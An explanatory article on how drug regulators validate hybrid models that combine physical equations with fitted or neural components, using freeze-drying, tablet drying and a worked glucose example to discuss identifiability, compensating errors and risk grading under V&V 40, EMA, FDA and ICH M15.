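# How regulators validate hybrid mechanistic and learned models, and what AI assurance can take from it

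## What is a hybrid model, and what do regulators check?

A hybrid model is a mathematical model of a real process that combines known scientific laws with a relation fitted to data. Engineers build such models for chemical reactors, water treatment plants and the machines that make medicines. In a medicine factory, the model's output can help decide how long to dry a batch, or even whether to release it, so the agencies that license medicines want evidence that the output is reliable enough for that use.

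Scientists from two of those agencies, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the European Medicines Agency (EMA), sort process models into three types in *An examination of process models and model risk frameworks for pharmaceutical manufacturing* (O'Connor, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2024), which gives their personal views, not agency policy. A mechanistic model represents the physical, chemical or biological phenomena that drive a process, such as heat flow into a vial. A learned model takes its input-output relation from data. Regulators usually call it "empirical", engineers often call it "data-driven", and the FDA and EMA scientists put AI models in this class. A hybrid model combines the two, as when an engineer couples an AI model to a mechanistic one. EMA's *Preliminary QIG Considerations regarding Pharmaceutical Process Models* (2024) uses the same three types and also calls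 hybrids "semi-empirical".

Hybrid models vary widely, from textbook physics equations with one constant adjusted to match factory data to sets of reaction equations that contain a neural network.

### Two ways to join the parts

In a serial hybrid, the learned part supplies a quantity that the equations need and that nobody can derive from theory. *Integrated hybrid modelling of lignin bioconversion*, a study of microbes that convert compounds from wood, has a compact example:

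dX/dt = μ · X

Here X is the amount of living material in the tank, and the equation specifies only that growth is proportional to X. A neural network estimates the growth rate μ from X and the concentrations of glucose and two other compounds. Modellers can first infer μ at each time step and then train the network on those values, or they can do both in a single optimisation. The same μ appears in the equation for glucose, so growth in the model always uses up glucose, even if the network's estimate of μ is badly wrong. *DNA* (2026), a paper on models of industrial plants, describes the same arrangement in gold extraction, where a neural network estimated unknown reaction rates and passed them to a mechanistic model of the leaching tank.

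In a parallel hybrid the equations run by themselves and the learned part corrects their answer. *Mechanism-Guided Residual Lifting and Control Consistent Modeling for Pneumatic Drying Processes* (2025) uses a plain sum:

y = m(u) + e(z)

The term m(u) is the mechanistic prediction from the process inputs u, and e(z) is a learned estimate of the remaining error. The input z contains the outside conditions and the mechanistic model's estimates of conditions inside the dryer. A flexible correction can start to compensate for errors that the physics should explain. To prevent this, the modellers first remove whatever constants, linear terms and key physical quantities can account for, so the learned part fits only the fast, local remainder. Some plants need both arrangements at once. *Bridging data and theory*, a paper on drug crystallisation, adds a nested form.

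The usual argument for hybrid models is that their equations still hold outside the range of the training data. *Digital Twins in Biopharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2025) reports a test on hamster-cell cultures that produce antibodies. The modellers trained on runs that yielded less than 580 milligrams per litre and tested on runs that yielded more. The hybrid's error rose by 5–10%, while the error of purely learned models rose by 50–80%. Those learned models used partial least squares, a linear regression method and a fairly weak baseline, so the gap probably overstates the hybrid's advantage. The same review describes a study that attached three different learners (a neural network, a random forest and XGBoost) to one mechanistic model and found no significant difference in how well they predicted. That result suggests that much of the predictive accuracy came from the equations. Combining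 equations with a learned component also creates new difficulties for anyone who has to validate the whole model.

### Two models in medicine factories

Freeze-drying preserves medicines that would spoil as liquids, including many vaccines and proteins. Operators freeze the filled vials on shelves, then lower the pressure in the chamber and warm the shelves so that the ice turns straight into vapour. This stage, called primary drying, takes the longest. Warmer shelves shorten it, but the product can collapse in the vial above a critical temperature. Finding good settings by experiment is expensive. O'Connor and colleagues put the cost of one technical run for a biological product at up to $1 million.

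The model balances the heat that enters from the shelf against the heat that the sublimating ice takes up. The vapour has to escape through the layer that has already dried, and modellers have to measure how strongly that layer resists for each formulation. Tchessalov, Maglio and colleagues (2023), in *Practical Advice on Scientific Design of Freeze-Drying Process*, describe the resistance with an empirical curve:

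R = a + b·h / (1 + c·h)

Here h is the thickness of the dry layer in centimetres, and a, b and c are adjustable constants. This model also has the serial structure, but it uses a formula with three constants where the wood-compound model uses a neural network.

Another fitted number, the "GMP factor", corrects for the move from laboratory to factory. It is named after good manufacturing practice, the rules for running a medicine factory. Sterile plants have very few airborne particles for ice to form on, so the water freezes at a lower temperature and the dried layer resists the vapour more. Modellers derive the factor from the difference in drying time between laboratory and manufacturing cycles, according to *Recent trends in pharmaceutical freeze-drying and control strategies* (Rhieu, Korang-Yeboah and colleagues, 2025). The factor is 1.5 in one worked example in American Pharmaceutical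 Review's *An Industry Perspective on the Application of Modeling to Lyophilization*.

One company built such a model from small-scale experiments, simulated many combinations of shelf temperature, pressure and drying time, and used the results to set the cycle for its commercial dryer. A single technical run confirmed the predictions. O'Connor and colleagues report that the commercial drying cycle fell from 80 hours to 42. According to American Pharmaceutical Review, a standard primary drying model is typically off by about 1°C in product temperature and 10–30% in drying time. That is accurate enough for choosing a cycle that someone then tests, but a plant that relied on the model alone to decide when to stop drying would need a generous margin.

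The other example comes from tablet making, where a fluid-bed dryer blows warm air up through wet granules. Granules that end up too wet or too dry spoil the next steps. Engineers built a soft sensor, which is software that estimates a property from other measurements. They derived the model's form from mass and energy balances, set its parameters from experiments, and fed it live readings of temperature, air flow and humidity. A controller then adjusted the incoming air according to the estimated moisture. O'Connor and colleagues report that in commercial production this cut drying time by 20%, variation in tablet weight by 50%, and variation in tablet hardness by 30%.

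American Pharmaceutical Review's *GMP Implementation of Advanced Process Control in Tablet Manufacturing* describes what looks like the same project, at a Pfizer plant, and reports a 24% reduction in drying time. As safeguards, a near-infrared probe measured moisture alongside the soft sensor, the system used whichever reading seemed more reliable, and control returned to the old fixed recipe if a critical part failed.

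The freeze-drying model was used before routine production began, whereas the dryer model acts on every batch. Regulators call a model's stated role and scope its context of use, which largely determines how much evidence they want. In both models, the learned part is only a few fitted constants inside well-understood physics. Anyone applying lessons from these cases to large neural networks has to account for that difference.

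Such models are not yet routine either. Rhieu and colleagues, who work at the FDA, examined 162 applications for freeze-dried medicines that the agency assessed between 2020 and 2023. In 37% of the generic-drug applications, the company had developed its drying cycle by trial and error. Fewer than 3% used SMART, a model-based tool that keeps the product below its collapse temperature.

### What the checks consist of

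To illustrate the regulators' vocabulary, suppose a baker buys a program that uses the oven temperature and the weight of the dough to predict when a loaf is done.

The loaf has to be cooked through in the middle. In medicine, a property that must stay within limits, such as the dose in each tablet, is called a critical quality attribute. The baker weighs the dough, holds the oven at a set heat, takes the bread out when the program signals and cuts open one loaf per tray. In a factory, this planned set of measurements and actions is called the control strategy. Because the program is only one part of that strategy, regulators look at what else would catch a mistake, such as cutting open a loaf, before they decide how much evidence to require for the model.

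Verification means checking that the equations and code are implemented and solved correctly. The baker could work through one case by hand and see whether the program gets the same answer. Validation means checking how well the program represents the real oven and dough for the job it has to do. For this, EMA expects independent test data and performance criteria that the company has fixed beforehand. The baker would test the program on fresh loaves that were not used to build it, with a tolerance chosen before baking them. The comparison also needs a trusted independent measurement, called a reference method. For bread, this might be a thermometer pushed into the centre of the loaf. For tablets, it is often a laboratory assay of the active ingredient.

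A model can solve its equations correctly and still be wrong about the product. American Pharmaceutical Review describes a freeze-drying team that assumed, from similar protein formulations, that its product would tolerate about −30°C. The measured temperature followed the calculated curve at first, then diverged once the product passed −32°C. At about that point the product had visibly collapsed. The resistance in the equations probably no longer matched the material in the vial, a mismatch that checking the code would not have revealed.

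A dossier is all the evidence a company submits for approval. For a baker, it would be a folder that the food authority had to accept before the baker could sell any bread.

### Who does the checking, and with what force

The FDA assesses applications for the US market and inspects factories with its own staff. In the European Union, EMA runs the scientific assessment of medicines for which companies seek a single EU-wide licence, the European Commission grants the licence, and national authorities inspect the factories. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) brings regulators and industry together to agree on common guidelines, but it does not license medicines or inspect factories. The guidelines are meant to keep companies from facing different technical requirements in each region.

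Companies must follow laws and regulations, which include the federal rules on good manufacturing practice in the US, and the medicines legislation and manufacturing rules in Europe. Guidance is mostly advisory, so a company may depart from an FDA guidance document if it meets the legal requirement some other way. EMA guidelines work similarly, though a company that departs from one should expect to justify it. An ICH guideline takes effect only when a regulator adopts it, and the FDA adopts ICH guidelines as guidance. EMA's 2024 text on process models carries even less weight, because the agency published it as current thinking and invited comments. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers' V&V 40, the source of much of the thinking on model risk, is a voluntary standard for medical devices that drug regulators have borrowed.

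Approval makes some of this advice enforceable. For a medium- or high-risk model, EMA wants the dossier to define the model's scope, including its intended use, its acceptance criteria and the conditions under which the model has met them. Later changes within that scope generally fall under good manufacturing practice alone, while changes outside it need a formal application to vary the licence.

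The agency does not generally expect companies to submit their algorithms, and companies can keep their code verification records at the factory. An assessor reviewing a submission therefore mostly judges evidence of performance. Seeing how the company checked its code requires a site visit.

The problems inspectors record there are often more mundane. Rhieu and colleagues reviewed 201 FDA inspection reports from 2015 to 2019 on plants that freeze-dry injectable medicines. In 104 of them, inspectors recorded objections tied to freeze-drying, 1.8 on average. About three quarters of the objections concerned the visual inspection of finished vials, cleaning and sterility, or the handling of half-stoppered vials on their way into the dryer. Another 12% concerned the running of the drying cycle, including undefined critical limits and unreviewed process data. A further 9% concerned equipment and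 computer systems, including user accounts that gave everyone the same access. None of the categories covers the accuracy of a model's predictions, perhaps because so few of these plants relied on a model.

In work on high-stakes AI systems, the dossier roughly corresponds to an assurance case, also called a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. The rough counterpart of the inspection is an audit, in which someone independent of the developer examines the system, its records or the developer.

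## Why is a hybrid model harder to validate than its parts?

A hybrid model can match the measurements in a dossier almost perfectly even when one of its equations is wrong, because training adjusts the learned part to compensate for the error. The error may then go unnoticed until someone uses the model under new conditions or for a new purpose.

### A perfect fit with the wrong yield

Take a tank of cells that turn glucose into biomass, with invented numbers. The true yield is 0.4, meaning that each gram of glucose becomes 0.4 grams of cells. The cells use 2.0 grams of glucose per litre every hour, so they grow by 0.4 × 2.0 = 0.8 g/L an hour. (Real growth rates change over time. Constant ones keep the arithmetic simple.)

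An engineer builds a serial hybrid of this tank from two equations:

growth = Y · q

change in glucose = −q

The engineer takes the yield, Y = 0.5, from an older publication. Theory does not supply the rate of glucose use, q, so the model has to learn it from the only training data, which are measurements of biomass. Biomass rises by 0.8 g/L an hour. Training therefore settles on q = 1.6, which fits the data perfectly because 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8.

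A batch starts with 20 g/L of glucose and runs until the glucose is gone. All amounts in the table are in grams per litre.

| Hours | Biomass gained, real | Biomass gained, model | Glucose left, real | Glucose left, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 10 | 12 |
| 10 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| 12.5 | 8 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Real growth stops at 10 hours with 8 g/L gained. The model predicts 10 g/L at 12.5 hours, a quarter too much.

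The usual checks can miss this. The software solves its equations correctly, so verification finds no error. The model also matches new test batches if they end within ten hours and only biomass is measured. A glucose measurement at hour 5 would have revealed the problem, because the tank contains 10 g/L and the model predicts 12. At hour 10 the model predicts 4 g/L of glucose when none is left, so a controller relying on it would feed the cells too late.

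That kind of mistake matters in a real plant because, as O'Connor and colleagues note, glucose outside its target range can harm both the cells and the quality of the product. They add that Raman spectroscopy, which identifies substances from scattered light, can measure glucose while the tank is running, so the missing measurement is often obtainable. They also describe a real controller that combines a glucose balance with a linear learned model and uses the glucose level as an input.

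Engineers knew about compensating errors before anyone put neural networks into simulations. *Linking Models and Experiments, Volume 2*, an engineering proceedings, warns that if a simulation lacks a vital principle, calibrating it or correcting its bias will give disappointing results because of compensating effects. A neural network can compensate in far more ways than a single constant can. Erin Acquesta of Sandia National Laboratories, who models epidemics, calls networks that correct a model's equations a valuable tool but finds that they create new problems for verification and validation. Acquesta proposes using learned models as stand-ins for detailed simulations, which keeps the scientific knowledge in the simulation.

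### When the data cannot choose between answers

Fitting the yield during training as well would not have corrected the glucose model. Yield and glucose use affect growth only through their product, so biomass data can determine only that product. A yield of 0.25 with a use of 3.2 fits the data as well as 0.5 with 1.6 or 0.8 with 1.0. But the final gain is 20 times the yield, so the three models predict gains of 5, 10 and 16 g/L.

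Modellers call a parameter identifiable if the data determine a single value for it. Here neither parameter is identifiable, and even a thousand more biomass readings from the early hours would not change that. Adding glucose readings makes both identifiable, because their slope gives q = 2.0 and the yield is then 0.8 / 2.0 = 0.4.

Takeishi (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation*, puts the problem in general form. Write θ for the unknown constants in the equations, φ for the adjustable weights of the learned part, and L(θ, φ) for the misfit to the data. For any choice of constants, training looks for the best weights:

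J(θ) = min over φ of L(θ, φ)

If the learned part is flexible enough, J(θ) is about equally small for every θ, so the data give no reason to prefer the true constants. In the extreme case, the network fits everything by itself and the equations are not used. Adding the network can therefore make the constants unidentifiable even when they were identifiable in the equations alone. Takeishi remarks that the problem would become trivial if modellers had data on the intermediate quantity that the equations pass to the network.

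The order of the parts also matters. According to *Hybrid Generative Modeling for Incomplete Physics* (2025), a network that acts on the output of the equations can override them, but one that feeds into the equations cannot bypass them. The glucose model's learned rate feeds into its equations, yet the wrong yield remained, so this safer order doesn't ensure that the equations' constants are right.

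Modellers have partial remedies. In a parallel hybrid, they can penalise the size of the learned correction, which forces the equations to explain as much as they can. Nested hybrids have no equally obvious penalty, and Takeishi reports that the standard one, on the size of the network's weights, does little to help recover the right constants. In the glucose model, a penalty on the learned rate would push it below 1.6, further from the true 2.0. Takeishi's own method looks for solutions where small changes to the network's weights barely affect the fit, on the theory that a wrong constant needs a finely tuned network to compensate for it. That is plausible, but Takeishi says the method is not guaranteed to work for every problem. *On the Identifiability of Hybrid Deep Generative Models* (2026) starts from the established result that a naive model with hidden variables is unidentifiable,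 and looks for conditions under which a hybrid version would be identifiable.

Hybrids with no neural network have the same trouble. Chromatography columns, which purify proteins, need models with many parameters, and O'Connor and colleagues note that estimating those parameters from measurements can leave a wide range of possible values for each. *Bridging data and theory* describes a neural network that infers how fast crystals form, grow, clump and break from readings of particle size. Its developers tested it on laboratory lactose, silica and an industrial drug process, the most varied set of tests in the review. The review still calls inferring one unique set of rates ill-posed.

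Every candidate pair gives the same biomass at hour 6, so any of them will do for someone who only wants that number. But some decisions, such as when to add glucose, depend on one of the parameters separately, and then it matters which pair is right.

### Equations that reach further than the data

A mass balance holds at both 50 and 5,000 litres, and the hamster-cell test gives some support to using hybr models beyond their data. But the data support the learned part only under the conditions they cover, and the combined model's output doesn't show when a prediction falls outside those conditions.

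Viceconti, Pappalardo and colleagues (2021), in *In silico trials*, explain why this is less of a problem for pure physics. They split the gap between a measured value O and a predicted value Ô into three parts:

O − Ô = α + ε + ν

Here α comes from uncertainty in the observational data, ε from gaps in the scientific knowledge behind the model, and ν from solving the equations approximately. If α averages out to zero over many experiments, and verification has shown that ν is tiny, then the average error in validation is an estimate of ε. A modeller can go slightly beyond the tested conditions by also assuming that ε stays small and fairly constant over a wide range and then worsens smoothly. For example, a model that treats a metal part as perfectly elastic is accurate until the metal begins to deform permanently, and then gets steadily worse.

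Viceconti and colleagues find it hard to say anything about how ε varies with the inputs in what they call grey-box models, which include hybrids. The glucose model's biomass error is exactly zero for ten hours, then starts to grow with no warning in the earlier data. As a first educated guess, Viceconti and colleagues advise testing at many points within the range of validated inputs and never trusting a prediction outside it.

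In the wood-compound model, the equations calculate the network's inputs as the run proceeds. A run can therefore start from settings that the engineers have tested and still reach a mixture that was not in the network's training data. A validity domain that lists only the control-panel settings would not exclude such a run.

Rates of crystal formation and growth that hold in the laboratory often fail at pilot or factory scale, and *Bridging data and theory* finds that hybrid models have the same weakness. None of the hybrid studies it covers showed robust scale-up confirmed by experiments. According to the review, hybrids are also less reliable outside their data than purely mechanistic models whose rates are well known. One benzophenone study cut the error in predicted crystal sizes from 5.29% to 1.1% by replacing the usual rate formulas with a neural network, but the model's behaviour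 outside its training conditions remains unknown. The freeze-drying model that did scale up successfully had only a few fitted constants.

### Testing the whole and testing the parts

Suppose somebody corrects the mistaken yield in the glucose model to 0.4 but leaves the learned rate unchanged. Predicted growth falls to 0.4 × 1.6 = 0.64 g/L per hour, so a model that used to fit perfectly is now 20% too low. Anyone judging the change by overall accuracy would reverse it, even though it improved the equation.

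A hybrid model therefore needs other tests in addition to tests of the whole. The most direct is to measure what passes between the parts, as with glucose. Another is to replace the learned part with something simpler and see how much the predictions change. Takeishi describes an earlier training method built on that comparison, which could serve equally well as a test. If altering the equations hardly changes the predictions, the equations are probably contributing little.

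Testing a hybrid model in simulation can miss errors in its physics. In one aspirin study covered by the review *Bridging data and theory*, the same crystallisation model supplied the physics for training and stood in for the real plant. The hybrid performed well, but the test could not have revealed an error in that model's equations, because the simulated plant used the same equations. Adding random noise to the simulated data does not fix this. Most of the control studies in the review were done only in simulation.

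The parts also need monitoring once production starts. According to RAPS, the society of regulatory affairs professionals, FDA said it was not aware of any process model whose assumptions had been shown to stay valid in routine manufacturing, with a way for the manufacturer to detect when an assumption fails. FDA's example is a model of a continuous mixer that assumes uniform mixing. If powder starts to clump on the walls, the model cannot detect it.

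### A standard written for physics

The device standard V&V 40 covers physics-based models and has a modeller assess the model's form and inputs, among other things. O'Connor and colleagues report that these checks translate poorly to learned models, which have no written set of equations to examine. Their assumptions are in the data, so a reviewer has to check whether the data represent the context of use. Viceconti and colleagues argue that purely learned models are never truly validated, because the only evidence for them is their past successes. They think V&V 40 can still be useful for grey-box models, with the caution about untested inputs.

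A hybrid needs both sets of questions, and the glucose model shows how a reviewer might still miss a problem. Its equations have the right form, and its biomass data are accurate and representative of the first ten hours. A reviewer following V&V 40 closely would rightly ask where the yield of 0.5 came from, but a perfect fit makes it tempting to skip that question.

FDA's guidance on models for medical devices, which builds on V&V 40, covers the first-principles components of hybrid models but excludes standalone machine learning, as agency scientist Pras Pathmanathan explained in the FDA webinar *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2024). This leaves companies with little direction on the learned component, or on whether it is compensating for errors in the first-principles components.

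Committees at the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) have been working on extensions for manufacturing, machine learning and pharmaceutical products. The published worked example of V&V 40 (ASME, 2026) is still a physics problem, a fatigue test on part of a knee implant. Joshua Kaizer of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, who chairs the machine-learning committee, thinks it is unclear whether learned models need a separate framework. Kaizer's *Credibility Assessment Framework for Machine Learned Models, Revisited* treats physics-based models as a special case of data-driven models, in which the modeller knows more than the current data show. Hybrids would fit naturally into this framework, but the modeller's extra knowledge would still have to be correct.

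### Why regulators grade the use and not the type

EMA names hybrid models in its 2024 text but says almost nothing specific to them. EFPIA, the European drug industry federation, pointed this out that year in its *Submission of comments on 'Preliminary QIG Considerations regarding Pharmaceutical Process Models'*. It observed that the document makes no further use of the three model types and doesn't define "hybrid", and suggested either deleting the types or stating that all three are in scope. The criticism is almost entirely fair, though EMA does ask companies to state the type of a medium- or high-risk model and lets them cite published literature in support of a mechanistic one. EMA also asks them to justify the source's relevance, which matters because the glucose engineer's yield of 0.5 came from the literature too.

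*Bridging data and theory*, published in July 2026, finds limited consensus on how to validate complex hybrid models and no agreed framework for combining their mechanistic and learned parts. Jakeman, Barba and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that good practice in scientific machine learning in general has lagged behind use.

There is a decent case for leaving things this way. The harm a model can do depends on what people use it for. EMA grades risk by combining model influence with decision consequence. It treats a model that tracks powder through a tablet line as medium risk when a near-infrared probe also checks the powder, and as high risk when no related measurement does, though the equations are the same. Rules based on model type would also be hard to enforce. Pathmanathan said in the webinar that there is no clear way to separate first-principles models from data-driven ones, and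 "hybrid" covers both a formula with three fitted constants and a large neural network. A rule strict enough for the network would be too strict for the formula. Regulators also have few cases to learn from. Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA review details use of manufacturing process models in drug applications*, reports that FDA staff counted at least 15 approved applications with process models between 2012 and 2025, from eight companies.

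Industry mostly agrees with EMA that risk should be judged against the scope of use. ISPE (2024), a society of pharmaceutical engineers, called EMA's thinking on this helpful, and EFPIA wants every assessment to begin from the context of use. But EFPIA also complains that EMA does not explain how moving between scales differs for mechanistic and data-driven models, which in effect asks for a rule based on model type.

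Both requests make sense, because an assessor needs to know a model's use to decide how much evidence to require, and how it is built to decide what to test. A precise context of use partly settles what to test. "Predict biomass during the first eight hours" requires biomass data, and "predict when the glucose runs out" requires glucose data. But the assessor also has to know which quantity links the parts, and for medium-risk models EMA asks for an outline of the model's development, not model-specific details. Eglovitch reports that FDA has sometimes built its own models and calibrated them with the applicant's data. For the glucose tank, that would help only if the agency's modellers had a better source for the yield, since their model would fit the applicant's biomass readings just as well with the wrong yield.

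## How do regulators decide how much proof a model needs?

Regulators want more evidence for a model when its errors could do more harm. Someone therefore has to grade the possible harm as low, medium or high before most of the testing. The company that built the model usually proposes a grade and gives its reasons, and the agency accepts them or objects. The grade largely determines how much validation evidence the company has to produce.

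The method of grading has changed a good deal since 2011, and regulators still don't apply it consistently.

### One scale, based on the model's role

ICH's *Points to Consider (R2)* (2011), a set of practical notes for companies, sorts models by how much they contribute to assuring a medicine's quality. A low-impact model helps with development work, such as finding a good formulation. A medium-impact model helps assure quality but is not the only indicator of it. A high-impact model is a significant indicator of quality, such as a calibration model that lets a near-infrared instrument replace the laboratory assay of a tablet. The same scale applies to models built from physical laws, from data or from both.

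A model's impact rating can rise when its use changes. ICH gives the example of a statistical model that monitors a production line for unusual behaviour. The model is probably medium-impact if a laboratory still tests the finished product in the traditional way, and high-impact if it helps to replace that test.

O'Connor and colleagues call this approach one-dimensional because it grades a model only by its influence on decisions about quality. Their example is two near-infrared models that check whether powder is evenly mixed, one for a high-dose drug that mixes easily and one for a low-dose drug that doesn't. If the low-dose drug is poorly mixed, some tablets could contain far too much of it or almost none. The 2011 scale gives both models the same grade because they do the same job in the factory, even though an error in the low-dose model could matter much more to a patient.

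### Adding the harm of a wrong decision

The device standard V&V 40, published in 2018, grades a model on two factors. Before rating either, the modeller has to write down two things:

- The question of interest is the specific question or decision that the model helps to settle.
- The context of use has to cover the model's role and scope, and also what other evidence people will use alongside it.

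Model influence is the weight given to the model's output relative to the other evidence. Decision consequence is how much harm a wrong answer to the question could cause. The standard puts influence on the horizontal axis of a grid and consequence on the vertical axis, so risk rises towards the top right corner. Using this grid, O'Connor and colleagues suggest that the high-dose blend model is low risk and the low-dose one is medium risk.

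The grid has spread beyond physics-based device models. FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a draft guidance on AI models for medicines, cites the standard as the source of the first three of its seven steps: define the question, define the context of use, and assess the model risk. So although a hybrid model doesn't fit neatly under either this draft or FDA's device guidance, a company would grade its risk in much the same way under both.

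### FDA's two examples

Both examples in FDA's draft are hypothetical. In one, a company is testing Drug A, which can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant stayed in a clinic for 24 hours after the dose, and the data showed that some had been at low risk. For a new trial, the company wants to use an AI model to predict each participant's risk from baseline characteristics and laboratory values. Those predicted to be at low risk would go home after the dose and be monitored only as outpatients.

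The question of interest is which participants can safely skip the stay in the clinic. Only the model will be used to answer it, so influence is high. If the model wrongly classes a participant as low risk, they could have the reaction at home without proper treatment, so consequence is also high, and so is the overall model risk.

Drug B, in the other example, is an injectable medicine in multi-dose vials. The volume in each vial is a critical quality attribute. An underfilled vial can lead to a medication error, because a nurse may be unable to draw up the labelled amount or may combine vials to make up one dose. The manufacturer wants to use an AI camera system to check the fill level of every vial.

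FDA rates the consequence as high, because a wrong volume would seriously affect the product's quality. But the manufacturer also measures the volume in a representative sample of vials before releasing each batch, so FDA rates the camera's influence as low and the overall risk as medium.

That low rating for influence seems lenient. The sample would almost certainly reveal a fault that affected the whole batch, but it is a poor check on occasional bad vials. If 10 vials in a batch of 10,000 are underfilled and the laboratory measures 20, the chance that it measures any of the underfilled ones is about 2%, so the camera is nearly the only protection against them. FDA's rating is easier to defend if the sample test would have been acceptable without any camera, because then a vial that the camera misses leaves patients no worse off than they would be without it. FDA doesn't discuss this, and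 its question, whether the vials meet the volume specification, covers both batch-wide faults and occasional bad vials.

FDA has not finalised the draft, as far as its public pages show. In mid-2026 the agency still marked it as not for implementation. FDA's web page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*, which already lists the principles FDA developed with EMA and published in January 2026, also calls it a draft.

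### EMA's longer list

In its 2024 text on process models, EMA also combines influence with consequence, but it asks companies to consider many other factors, including how often other measurements check the process, how critical the manufacturing step is, whether production is continuous or in batches, and how risky the medicine itself is. A narrow margin between the medicine's effective and harmful doses would raise the grade.

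EMA's list also includes the model's performance, which is a little circular because the grade is supposed to determine how much evidence of good performance the company must show. If a company can lower the grade by pointing to good performance, it could have to prove less because it has assumed the result. A cautious assessor would probably let poor early results raise the grade but wait for validation before letting good results lower it.

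EMA also asks companies to assess each model in isolation, then together with the rest of the control strategy. ISPE asked EMA to drop the first part, arguing that a model's risk depends entirely on its context of use. ISPE is right about the definition, and FDA likewise says that model risk is not intrinsic to the model. But EMA's request makes sense if it means grading the model in its intended use as if no other test existed, then regrading it with the other tests included. Comparing the two grades would show an assessor how much the company is relying on those tests. EMA does not spell this out, and it would be worth adding.

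EMA discussed the text with about 120 people from industry, universities and regulators in June 2024. According to EMA's *3rd Listen and Learn Focus Group (LLFG) meeting report* (2024), most companies were used to the ICH's "impact" scale. EMA said it prefers "risk" because that accounts for the model's role in the whole control strategy, including other controls that might catch an error. The ICH scale, from 2011, already does this in part, because it gives a lower grade to a model that isn't the sole indicator of quality. EMA's approach differs mainly in also considering the harm that a wrong decision could do.

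After the meeting, EMA planned to clarify the concept of model risk and its link to patients. EMA's *3-year rolling work plan for the Quality Innovation Group (QIG)* (2025), dated December, lists the text as still to be finalised in 2025 or 2026. IFPMA (2026), the international drug industry federation, still called it a draft in March 2026, and no final version seems to have appeared since.

### ICH M15 and how far a model departs from usual practice

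M15 is the most settled of these documents. The ICH adopted it on 29 January 2026 as *General Principles for Model-Informed Drug Development* (2026), and FDA issued it as final US guidance in June through the notice *M15 General Principles for Model-Informed Drug Development* (2026). It covers models used in developing a drug, such as those that predict how the body absorbs it or how patients respond to different doses. These can include machine learning, alone or combined with other methods, so a hybrid can fall within its scope. M15 is about drug development, so companies with manufacturing models still work from the 2011 notes and EMA's unfinished text.

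A company using M15 fills in an assessment table, with a separate table for each question of interest. It gives the context of use, then describes, rates and justifies each of four elements:

| Element | What the company rates |
|---|---|
| Model influence | The intended weight of the model's results, given the other evidence |
| Consequence of wrong decision | The possible harm to patients, including a drug that fails to work, and how likely that harm is |
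| Model risk | The two ratings above, combined |
| Model impact | How far the approach departs from what regulators normally accept for that question |

ICH's *Example of Assessment Table* (2026) shows a completed table for a company that wants to add a fixed-dose option for a medicine that doctors had prescribed by body weight.

Model impact, the new element, measures the distance from the regulatory standard for answering a question or, if no standard exists, from what regulators would expect. The term is an unfortunate choice because the 2011 notes use "impact" to mean something unrelated.

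Scott Marshall's *Model qualification and relief from regulatory review* shows how impact differs from influence in a table based on the draft guideline. Marshall said the table did not represent the ICH group's consensus. In three cases, a model provides the primary evidence, so its influence is high. Its impact is high if no regulator has qualified the model, meaning accepted it in advance for a defined scope, and low if the company uses a qualified model within that scope.

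A model can therefore be high-risk and low-impact if a company relies on it completely for a dangerous decision but uses methods that regulators have accepted many times. A new kind of hybrid model might be low-risk and high-impact if it only adds support for a conclusion that a clinical trial has already established.

ICH uses the impact rating for planning and for early talks with regulators, but does not include it in model risk. That seems right for a measure of harm, because an unfamiliar method does not make a wrong dose more dangerous, though it may well make one more likely. ICH wants model evaluation to be in proportion to the risk and, at a minimum, to meet accepted standards for the method. There is little agreement on those standards for complex hybrids, so a company with a low-risk, high-impact model has to ask the agency what it will accept.

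### Counting the same safeguard twice

Much of the disagreement over grades comes from deciding which factor should account for another test. In a footnote to its draft, FDA says that companies should judge consequence "irrespective of how modeling is used", which means judging how bad a wrong answer to the question would be, no matter who or what gave it. Other evidence that answers the same question lowers the model's influence but doesn't change the consequence. FDA follows this rule in the vial example, where the sample test lowers the influence and the consequence stays high.

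Five months before that draft appeared, O'Connor and colleagues published case studies that work differently. In one, a machine-learning system predicts the protein concentration in a tank of growing cells a day ahead, so that operators can step in before a batch goes wrong. The system chooses among five kinds of learned model as the run proceeds. The FDA and EMA scientists rate its influence as medium. They rate the consequence as low, because laboratory measurements confirm the predictions and later controls would detect a bad product. The overall grade is low to medium.

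A laboratory measurement that confirms a prediction is a reason to give the prediction less weight, so under FDA's rule it should affect only the influence rating. The double counting is clearest in the scientists' tablet-line example, where the same near-infrared probe helps justify a medium rating for both influence and consequence. Their comparison of the high-dose and low-dose blends avoids this because the consequence rating depends on the product.

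A simple formula shows why this matters. Regulators rate these things in words and do not calculate them, but the expected harm from using a model is roughly

harm = p · m · h · S

Here p is the chance that the model is wrong, m is the chance that no other evidence corrects the decision, h is the chance that a wrong decision then hurts someone, and S is how severe the harm is. Influence corresponds to m, and consequence corresponds to h and S. Validation is supposed to show that p is small.

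Suppose a laboratory test catches nine out of ten of the model's errors. That reduces m from 1 to 0.1, and the expected harm falls to a tenth. If the assessor also divides h by ten because of the same test, the expected harm appears to fall to a hundredth, which makes the model look ten times safer than it is. The company may then have to produce less evidence than it should.

Some safeguards lower the consequence of a wrong answer. Suppose the company testing Drug A added a blood test that also identified people at risk of the reaction. That would lower the model's influence, because the company would have other evidence on the same question. Suppose the company instead gave everyone it sent home an alarm and kept an ambulance ready. These measures wouldn't help identify people at risk, but they would lower the consequence of a wrong answer by making it less likely to kill someone. FDA allows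 for this by asking companies to consider the probability of harm as well as its severity.

Testing a finished batch is harder to classify because it happens after the model has run, like the ambulance, but also provides evidence about the product, like the blood test. An assessor could reasonably count it under either factor, but not both.

ICH had dealt with a closely related problem in 2011, in the same notes that set out the impact scale. It based the criticality of a quality attribute mainly on the severity of harm, judged before taking risk controls into account. Better controls reduce the risk but leave the attribute just as critical. Rating consequence by the attribute's criticality, as FDA does with the volume of a vial, would prevent most double counting.

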